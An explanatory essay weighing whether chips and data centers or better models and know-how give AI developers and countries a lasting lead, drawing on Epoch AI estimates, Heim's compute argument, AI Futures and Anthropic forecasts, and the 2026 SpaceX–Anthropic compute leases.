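# Chips and Data Centers or Better Models: Which Kind of AI Lead Lasts

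## What an AI lead is made of and what would make it last

AI companies compete to build the most capable systems, and governments compete to host those companies, or at least their data centers. A developer is usually said to be ahead when its best model can do things that no rival's model can do yet. But two developers can be equally far ahead for different reasons. One may have the most chips, while the other has fewer chips but a better model, or researchers who get more out of each chip. The difference matters when a rival tries to catch up, because the rival could copy a model file but would have to build its own data centers. People disagree about which kind of advantage lasts, and the answer matters for chip export policy and for whether a cautious leader could slow down without losing its lead.

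### Chips, weights and know-how

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and making or running one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, called compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in operations per second. A developer's compute stock is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, with the data centers and power to run them. To compare stocks made up of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2023) that would give the same total performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, give or take half a million.

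Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the file on servers they control and sell access to the model.

Know-how is everything that lets a developer get a better model from the same compute: algorithms, data, training recipes, and a good deal of unwritten skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates know-how to chips with two functions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ is how much computing a dollar buys. That budget yields a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ is the efficiency of the algorithms. More chips give a developer a larger *b*, better know-how improves *f*ₐ, and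 training produces the model's weights. Both functions improve over time, sometimes very fast: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Researchers often combine compute and know-how into "effective compute", which is raw training compute multiplied by gains in algorithms. By this measure, a developer whose methods need half the operations for the same result has twice the compute.

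### One stock, divided among three uses

Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training makes the final model. Experiments test ideas, usually at smaller scale, before a full training run. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. The compute available for inference is the developer's serving capacity, which limits how many copies of a model can run at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of using chips to regulate AI, explains that the compute a deployed model needs is roughly the model's size times the number of copies running.

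Final training runs account for a small share of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual computation than of the spending. Still, the size of a finished model's training run is a poor guide to what its developer spent to get there. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5,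 according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, while OpenAI's research and development compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Inference competes for the same chips. In 2025 OpenAI's compute went in roughly equal parts to inference and to research and development, by Epoch AI's reckoning; a year earlier the research side had the larger share. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked through the prospectus that the company published in October 2026 and found that serving customers took at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. Anthropic describes its compute there as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and reports that customers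 want more than it can supply. Each chip on an experiment is therefore a chip that could have been earning money. (The claim that most AI compute goes to inference, which appears in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is about the whole industry, with its search engines and translation services, and does not conflict with these figures.)

A developer with ten times a rival's chips may run only slightly more experiments than the rival if it uses most of those chips to serve customers.

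### How the assets differ

| | Compute stock | Model weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others copy it? | No. Someone has to manufacture every further chip | Yes, at almost no cost, once they have the file | In part. Published methods are easy to copy, unwritten skill is not |
| Can others buy or rent it? | Yes, where supply and export rules allow | Sometimes. Developers mostly sell access and keep the file | Mainly by hiring the people who have it |
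| Does it lose value with time? | Yes, over years, as newer chips do more per dollar | Yes, often within months, as better models appear | Yes, but unevenly. Some methods stay useful for years |
| Does one user's use exclude another's? | Yes | No | No |

The last row explains much of the rest. Economists call a good rivalrous when one person's use of it leaves less for others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes computing hardware as a rivalrous physical good, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and aren't used up. While a chip is working on one job, that capacity is unavailable for other jobs, but a thief who copies a weights file leaves the owner's file intact. The thief still needs chips to run the copy, though, and a stolen model that can serve a few hundred users is not the same asset as the original serving hundreds of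 millions.

AI chips and the weights of leading models both become outdated, but the weights do so much faster. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, according to figures used by Pilz and colleagues. A chip bought today will still work in two years, but it will compete with chips that do twice as much for the money. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* counts GPT-5 as OpenAI's flagship only from August to December 2025, five months at most.

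Secrecy slows the spread of know-how but doesn't stop it. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that when developers keep such details to themselves, advances still spread through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change jobs.

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that an asset anyone can freely buy gives no lasting advantage. They argued that a lasting advantage comes from a stock a firm can only build up slowly, because a crash programme yields less than the same effort spread over more time. By that test, know-how looks like a better foundation than chips. But AI chips do not trade freely, because the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 and supply is short even for American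 buyers. Dierickx and Cool also add that a firm will find it extremely hard to stay ahead if its stock is slow to build and decays quickly, which could well describe the secrets of an AI developer.

### A ratio that holds and a time that holds

An AI lead can last in two senses that are easy to confuse. The leader can keep the same ratio over the follower, such as ten times as many chips this year and ten times as many next year. Or the follower can stay the same amount of time behind, for example by always reaching a given level of capability seven months after the first model to do so.

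Suppose that capability depends only on compute, that both sides use equally good methods, and that the leader always has ten times the follower's compute. When the leader reaches a new level, the follower needs its own compute to grow tenfold before it gets there too. If both stocks grow tenfold every year, that takes 12 months, and it will take 12 months for the next level and the one after. Now let growth slow to tenfold every two years. The ratio has not moved, but the lag has stretched to 24 months. If growth speeds up to tenfold every six months, the lag shrinks to six. In general

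lag in years = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor),

and the ratio alone settles nothing about the lag.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a follower with a tenth of its compute would need about 20 months to reach OpenAI's current stock. By the same calculation, a steady seven-month lag means the leader has about 2.2 times the follower's compute if compute grows fourfold a year, and about 3.8 times if it grows tenfold. In practice, a follower can have far less compute than these ratios imply and still trail by only months, because it does not have to rediscover everything the leader found.

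Know-how that spreads to everybody does not close a gap in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that if a new method doubles what each side gets from its chips, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Followers narrow the gap only through things that help them more than they help the leader. The most plausible case is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

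Pilz and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as two effects of the same improvement. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it over time. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spender moves on to new capabilities. In their illustration, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, followed by a middling company and then an individual, by which time the large investor's models are well past X. The large investor keeps its lead even as X spreads, so an observer who looks only at X will wrongly conclude that the lead has gone, or will miss the spread by looking only at the best available model.

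The value of a lead depends on the task, and neither the ratio nor the lag measures it. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them very little since. When performance is that close to its maximum, a tenfold advantage is nearly worthless. In share trading, or anywhere else that one side's gain is the other's loss, the side with a tiny advantage may take most of the profit. For work that depends on how many copies of a model run at once, the difference in the number of chips may matter more than the ratio or the lag. If a leader has 1 million chips and a follower has 100,000, the difference is 900,000. If both then grow tenfold, the difference rises to 9 million while the ratio stays the same.

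### Companies and countries, owners and tenants

A company's lead can differ from its country's, because a country's compute is spread over many developers, cloud companies and ordinary businesses, and none of them controls all of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. So a country can be far behind in total compute but close behind in its best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute, compares chips to production lines, in that a manufacturer with fewer lines can still make one flagship product but can't make as many units and has less room to try new products.

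A country can also have a large lead while its top companies are nearly tied. That commentary put American compute at roughly ten times China's, but the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 are so close that Epoch AI could not say with confidence which was ahead. If one American developer overtakes another, the overtaken company loses its lead while the national lead is unchanged.

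OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. SpaceX, which develops its own models, also rents data center capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. This is why a compute stock is defined by what an actor can use, not just what it owns. But renting makes that stock less secure than a count of chips suggests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). A government that relies on foreign data centers faces similar risks, including price rises, political interference and sabotage.

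Long contracts blur the distinction between renting and owning compute. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $114.5 billion to Google for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic expected to spend $518 billion or more over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity. A customer on those terms carries much of an owner's risk that the chips will age or stand idle, but lacks an owner's control. Although it is committed to paying, its lead in compute still depends on the supplier delivering.

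### Spending a lead on safety

People who worry about dangerous AI systems value a lead because its holder can use it to work on safety. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the term "burning a lead" for when a developer that is far enough ahead slows down on its own to do this, for only as long as it can without falling behind. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by how much time they assume, and his Plan C gives a leading company two to nine months. A later version, described in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes one to twelve months and has the company spend most of them on a pause before it hands further development over to AI systems. A developer ahead only in weights or know-how has just the time until rivals catch up. A developer ahead in chips can also move them from customers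 and capability experiments to safety research, and it keeps the chips afterwards, though it gives up revenue and perhaps some of its time lead. A developer with a lead may still be unwilling to use it this way. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, as The Indian Express reports in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is that the company does not intend to slow the frontier by itself.

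## The case that computing capacity is the lasting advantage

People who think compute is the lasting advantage mostly accept that good models spread. They argue that a rival with an equally good model but less compute would still be behind, because it could run fewer copies of the model and test fewer ideas for the next one. Lennart Heim, who then led research on compute at RAND, made this case about the United States and China in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in April 2025. Others have since applied much the same reasoning to companies.

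### What a country with few chips can do

Chinese developers kept producing competitive models despite American export controls. Heim's explanation is that training a leading model takes only a fraction of a developer's compute, so a country with far fewer chips than its rival can still gather enough for one good model. In his view, export controls hurt a whole industry more than they hurt any single training run.

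Heim compares such a country to a small manufacturer that can make its flagship product but struggles afterwards. A competitor with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over many more units, which lowers the cost of each, and it can risk some capacity on new product lines. Heim expects the same in AI, where the country with fewer chips can support fewer frontier developers, train fewer models at once, and serve fewer users at home and abroad. The spending gap is already large. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

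Heim also thinks the flagship itself may get harder to make. Leading training runs used two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands in 2025. To match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and would have to power them all and get them to work together.

Heim's most important step is to suggest thinking of AI systems as remote colleagues you have never met. How many of them an economy can employ depends on its compute, so with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many to work as China in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself. Their output would make the economy more productive, and the advantage would compound. Heim concludes that the true measure of leadership might be how widely a country uses AI, not whether it has the highest-scoring model.

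The tenfold figure is rough. In the chart in the version that RAND republished, the United States has 77% of total compute and China has 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. The number of AI workers depends on the model as well as the chips. If a Chinese model did the same work with half the computation, a tenfold lead in chips would give the United States only a fivefold lead in workers.

A bigger difficulty is that a country can have the chips to run ten times as many AI workers and not use them. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the race into compute, models and applications, and expects China to do best at applications. He says China's strategy is to accept models one to two years behind America's and put them into factories, robots and drones sooner, while the better American models answer questions in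 data centers. Heim does say that the compute advantage will matter a great deal "if leveraged strategically", but he leaves open whether American companies and agencies will do what the chips make possible.

### The forecast that China would catch up in 2025

Chinese models still trailed American ones on broader measures at the end of 2025, although Heim had opened his essay by forecasting that they would probably match them by then. Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading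 American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026 and put the gap between the two countries at roughly eight months.

Better evidence of parity came in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and cost 40% less. But Anthropic had already released a better model, Fable 5, in June. K3 also did significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks in joint British and American government tests (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

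Heim's main argument doesn't depend on the forecast. He granted parity to argue that it would matter less than people feared, so his conclusion holds even if China stayed seven months behind. The missed forecast is weak evidence against his claim that a country with little compute can catch up by concentrating its chips. If anything, it suggests that a shortage of chips holds back the models too, although a seven-month gap could have other causes. His claim that parity would be "neither permanent nor strategically decisive" remains untested, since China has not reached parity on the broad measures. Comparisons between models can't show whether ten times the compute brings ten times the useful work.

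### Why the largest investor reaches new capabilities first

In an earlier paper, Heim, Pilz and Brown give a reason to expect a developer that spends heavily to stay ahead even as its capabilities spread. When training gets cheaper, followers can reach existing capabilities more easily (the access effect), but the leader can also use the savings to reach new ones (the performance effect).

Suppose three developers have fixed training budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. In addition to the two-year doubling in computation per dollar, Pilz and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for one image recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If a new capability, X, costs $1 billion at the start, only the first developer can afford it. The cost takes about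 22 months to fall to $100 million and another 22 months to fall to $10 million. The table shows what each budget is worth at the starting prices.

| Fixed budget | At the start | After 22 months | After 43 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion (reaches X) | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion (reaches X) | $10 billion |
| $10 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion (reaches X) |

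All three developers have X within four years. By then, though, the largest can train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. It still has ten times the budget of the second developer and is still 22 months ahead. (Algorithms for language models improve at a different rate, so the months are only illustrative.)

Real budgets grow, and the largest have grown fastest. Suppose the first developer doubles its spending every two years, the pace that Pilz and colleagues give for large investors, while the second stays at $100 million. After two years the first has 20 times the second's budget. The second will need about 28 months to reproduce a capability that the first reaches at that point.

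The example also assumes that every developer gets the same improvements at once and that nobody can use a model they did not train. Leaders do better than the example suggests if they keep algorithms secret or design their own chips. Followers do better if a leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, because they avoid the cost of training. Followers also catch up where performance has a ceiling, but Pilz and colleagues point out that a large investor could still run more copies of its model, or run them faster, as in Heim's argument about workers.

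In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz concede that it is "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve. Their model counters one objection to the case for compute, that cheaper training must erode a big spender's lead, but it does not resolve the objections about copying.

### How many months a lead in chips is worth

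Those who expect American compute to prevail disagree widely about how far ahead it will keep the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario, written by a group of AI forecasters, in which China stays just three to six months behind through 2028. In the scenario, China steals American algorithms and trained model weights but never fully closes the gap.

A lead of three to six months may seem short, given the group's estimate that America has five times China's compute. The group explains that a developer's progress depends on the compute in a single project, and American compute is scattered over many companies. In the scenario, China gathers two thirds of its own compute into a national project with 10% of the world's advanced chips, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. If compute grows fourfold a year, the lag formula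 gives a lead of 3.5 to 6 months, which fits the scenario well. Stealing weights doesn't change the ratio, since the thief still has fewer chips to run the model and develop the next one.

AI Futures expects the decisive advances in 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still catching up. It agrees that China would be in a strong position if those advances came in the 2030s. By its account, the American advantage needs to last only a few years. The group has no chips or models to sell. It says it worries most about AI systems with the wrong goals and would prefer an international agreement to a race. But it wants the US government to make enforcing chip sanctions its first priority, and the scenario supports that demand.

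Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures, one with a much longer American lead. In that future, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match the American breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI quickly at home and selling cheap, adequate systems abroad.

Anthropic puts the current US lead at "at least several months" and says that it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says this would require the US government to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centers, and leaks of chipmaking equipment. The government would also have to curb distillation by Chinese developers and promote exports of American AI.

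Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. If compute grows fourfold a year, that ratio amounts to a lead of about 21 months, assuming that the leading developers are as far apart in compute as their countries and that the follower gains nothing by copying. The upper part of Anthropic's forecast range is therefore roughly the lead that chips alone would give if know-how did not spread. The forecast would have to be lower if it did not assume limits on distillation, so it depends on protecting know-how as well as on holding chips.

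Anthropic also disagrees with Heim about what matters most. It ranks the quality of models above adoption at home and distribution abroad, though it accepts that a country with slightly worse models could win by using them better. Heim thinks America could live with Chinese models as good as its own, whereas Anthropic wants to prevent even near-parity. Besides the security and safety reasons it gives, Anthropic has a commercial stake in its proposals, which would hamper competitors that sell cheaper models, make it harder for them to learn from Claude's outputs, and widen the market for American products.

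Alexander draws a different policy conclusion from the same advantage. He wants safety regulation, which his opponents say would hand the race to China. He treats a tenfold lead in compute as worth one to two years and guesses that the safety rules under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. The lead would then shrink from tenfold to about 9.8-fold, a loss of about five days if compute grows fourfold a year. His guess covers only modest rules, such as disclosure and testing for dangerous capabilities, and would not apply to a pause.

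### Whether better researchers could make up for fewer chips

China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctoral graduates in science and engineering. If its researchers found better algorithms, China might need fewer chips. AI Futures replies that algorithmic secrets leak in every direction, that American research is, if anything, ahead, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. It notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

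AI Futures uses its own model of AI progress to show how tight the limit on gains from talent is. In that model, a thousandfold increase in the research workforce, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster. AI Futures says that a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times "barely even registers" on this scale, but this understates the advantage. If the returns to talent follow a single power law, the model's result implies that a twofold increase makes progress about 1.4 times faster and a fourfold increase about 1.9 times faster. The true figures may be lower, because the added researchers in the model are better as well as more numerous. Such a speedup would not be negligible beside a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times.

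The point about leaks is a better reply, because American developers would soon learn whatever Chinese researchers discovered, and they would have more chips to use it on.

Anthropic goes further and argues that compute produces know-how. More chips allow more experiments, experiments turn up better algorithms, and better algorithms get more out of every chip. Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as AI models take over more of the research. But the loop widens a lead only if developers can keep their discoveries to themselves long enough to benefit from them. If discoveries leak as fast as AI Futures believes, both sides will soon have them, and the gap will again depend on the ratio of chips. Anthropic's forecast of a growing lead therefore depends on containing leaks, while AI Futures forecasts a small, steady lag that is compatible with them.

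Anthropic reports that the top Chinese developers name compute as a chief constraint, and eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes a similar mood that January. These executives have a reason to stress the shortage because they would like to buy American chips, but their statements still count as evidence because they would gain prestige by denying it.

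### A rival that can buy chips too

OpenAI applied the argument to a competitor in its own country. In April 2026 it sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which Kim reviewed and reported on in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, three times the previous year's, and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to have seven or eight gigawatts by the end of 2027. OpenAI expected its own capacity to be in the "low-double-digit range" by then and to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

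The memo described a self-reinforcing advantage in which new infrastructure lets OpenAI train better models and run them more cheaply, the savings pay for better products, and those products bring in customers and revenue. A company short of compute has to turn customers away or ration what they can use.

OpenAI called its build-up "materially ahead and widening". Its figures support this when the lead is measured in gigawatts. If "low double digits" means 10 to 12, the lead would grow from 0.5 gigawatts in 2025 to between 2 and 5. But the ratio was about 1.4 in 2025 and would be between 1.25 and 1.7, so the ratio might not increase. At OpenAI's threefold yearly growth, a ratio of 1.4 amounts to a lead of less than four months.

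OpenAI had strong reasons to make the case. Both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI needed to justify plans to spend about $600 billion on chips and data centers by the end of the decade. Quartz adds that OpenAI's share of American businesses' spending on AI had dropped from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's had climbed to 40%. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that the memo also went out just after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, Mythos. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, citing safety, but OpenAI pointed investors to an analyst's suggestion that Anthropic lacked the capacity to offer it more widely. If so, Mythos illustrates Heim's point about the flagship product, that a company can have an excellent model and too few chips to sell it.

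Anthropic then bought and rented more. That same week it announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic's spending had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's was growing only threefold a year, compared with Anthropic's fourfold. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports from a regulatory filing that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for capacity. By late November, Anthropic's compute commitments totaled about $895 billion and OpenAI's $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The two companies' best public models were then level on Epoch AI's index.

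OpenAI may well still have more computing capacity in operation than Anthropic, and either party can cancel the SpaceX agreements at 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in early 2027. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in commitments in less than eight months, because it had the revenue and suppliers were willing to deal with it. Chinese developers can't legally buy the best American chips in the same way, so the case that computing capacity is a lasting advantage is much stronger between the United States and China than between companies that share the American market.

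## The case that models and know-how are the lasting advantage

Anthropic could order so much computing capacity in 2026 because customers wanted to use Claude. People who think models and know-how matter most expect demand for a model to usually come first and the compute to follow. They accept that a developer needs a great deal of compute, but they argue that revenue from a better model can pay for chips, while having more chips is a less dependable way to get a better model.

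### Companies with many chips and no leading model

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a Second Thoughts essay on the state of AI in the second quarter of 2026, counts only five companies that can afford to develop a cutting-edge model. OpenAI and Anthropic lead, and the essay judges that the other three, Meta, xAI and Google, are not turning their spending into success.

Meta has never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model, which Second Thoughts attributes to dysfunction and turnover among the company's leaders. Google has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined. Yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred its Gemini model for coding, and several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude.

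Google is the weakest of these examples. The survey covered only coding tools, and a company's total stock of chips overstates what its model developers can use. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI were close, so DeepMind may have had no more computing power than OpenAI.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a better example. It built two enormous data centers, Colossus 1 and 2, in record time, and SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, relaying the New York Times, reports that Colossus used less than half its computing capacity during 2025. In July 2026 Musk publicly acknowledged Anthropic's lead, in the same week that his company launched Grok 4.5 to compete with it, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In August he renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". In November the head of SpaceX's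 AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

Some of those chips were less useful than their number suggests. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that the site combines different types of chip, which suits inference better than training. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange results, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. During inference, separate groups of chips can work on separate customer requests. xAI's chip count therefore overstated its training capacity, and building a cluster that trains well takes know-how.

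SpaceX then leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, took this as a sign that Grok would not remain a frontier model, because a company trying to stay at the frontier would not give up capacity (quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). Musk explained the lease by saying that training had already moved to Colossus 2. Even if Musk was right, xAI trailed despite having hundreds of thousands of chips.

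Meta and xAI have large compute stocks but do not lead, so compute alone is not enough. A developer may still need a large stock to lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the five companies that can afford to compete.

### Renting chips with the proceeds of a better model

Anthropic was short of chips when it made its deal with SpaceX. Its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, though it had planned for 10 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It rationed use by counting busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. In May it announced the SpaceX lease in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The lease was to provide more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts within a month, while a new data center of that size would have taken years to build. The same day, Anthropic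 doubled one set of usage limits and dropped the busy-hour penalty for many subscribers.

SpaceX and Anthropic could strike a deal because the chips were worth more to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. If a chip earns more running Claude than running Grok, both companies can gain when SpaceX rents it to Anthropic. Constantin puts the rent for Colossus 1 at $1.25 billion a month. Including later agreements, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, according to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

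Anthropic's revenue could increasingly support such bills. Its compute costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports. Those costs almost quadrupled over the year, but revenue grew much faster.

The lease is weaker evidence about what a model leader can count on in the future. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suggests three reasons for SpaceX's rental business: it wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, chips were scarce, and it was unusually good at building data centers. He thinks all three probably played a part. The first reason no longer applies, and the third would give SpaceX, the landlord, a lasting advantage in compute.

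A lab that rents compute also depends on the owner's goodwill. Musk reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

Renting computing power to Anthropic and Google could also help SpaceX catch up with them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* cites a regulatory filing in which Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026. With Anthropic's payments, SpaceX would receive about $4 billion a month, some of which it could spend on Grok. But Musk reportedly told his engineers that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen,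 2026) reports that SpaceX already makes more than half its money from renting to the two companies. SpaceX may therefore find that income hard to give up.

The shortage had already hurt Anthropic's service. *Second Thoughts* describes frequent outages and at least three occasions when attempts to save capacity made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, perform worse. In the same months, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which many users thought was as good as Anthropic's best widely available model. Leicht explains in *Cut Off* that a popular model doesn't free its developer from this problem, because an AI developer needs more compute for every additional user, while a software company can sell another license at almost no cost. The company with the leading model can solve a shortage by renting chips only if someone has chips to spare.

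### When more copies cannot replace a better model

Heim's argument about AI workers is based on how many copies of a model each side can run, but that number may matter little if none of the copies can do the job.

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 60% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5%. A developer with ten times the chips could give the weaker model ten attempts, which would raise the chance of at least one success to 5%. The weaker model would need about 180 attempts to match a single attempt by the stronger one, and it may need more because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone would then have to tell the successful attempt from the failures.

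The answer is very different if someone can check each step before the next one begins, because the weaker model can then retry the steps it fails. Two tries give it a 99% chance of getting a step right. It needs the second try on only one step in ten, so it matches the stronger model with about 10% more work, plus the work of checking. More copies or more attempts are therefore a good substitute for quality in programming with reliable automated tests, but not in long projects where mistakes surface late, which probably include much of research.

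Leicht argues that users who compete with each other, such as firms in the same market or attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, need the best AI, not just AI that is good enough. He adds that frontier capabilities have been getting more expensive to use, so a country with the best model still needs chips to take advantage of it.

### Using the best model to build the next one

A better model may also help its developer make further progress. Programming is a large part of AI research, and according to Second Thoughts, AI began to speed up its own development in 2026. In Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company has staked its business on this. He describes the core plan as "closing the loop", with each model helping to build a better successor, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

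Using AI to speed up AI research widens a lead only if the leader has a better research tool than its rivals. But AI developers sell their tools, sometimes to each other. The DeepMind engineers who wanted to keep Claude, for example, were using Anthropic's product to do Google's work. A leader could reserve its best model for its own researchers, but it would lose revenue that pays for chips. It would also need chips to run the AI systems doing the research and to test their ideas, so a developer that automates its research may want more compute than before.

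This kind of loop doesn't explain how OpenAI and Anthropic got ahead. Second Thoughts points out that until recently AI tools were too weak to speed up research much. It attributes their lead to a more familiar pattern in the technology industry, in which early success attracts investment, customers and talented staff, which bring further success.

Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI*, a report for investors, describes a similar advantage, in which customers' use of a model helps its developer improve it and the better model attracts more customers. Morningstar also expects experience with training models to accumulate. A training run can take months, small changes can greatly alter the result, and the developer learns whether they worked only after paying for the run. People who have trained models before can avoid some expensive mistakes.

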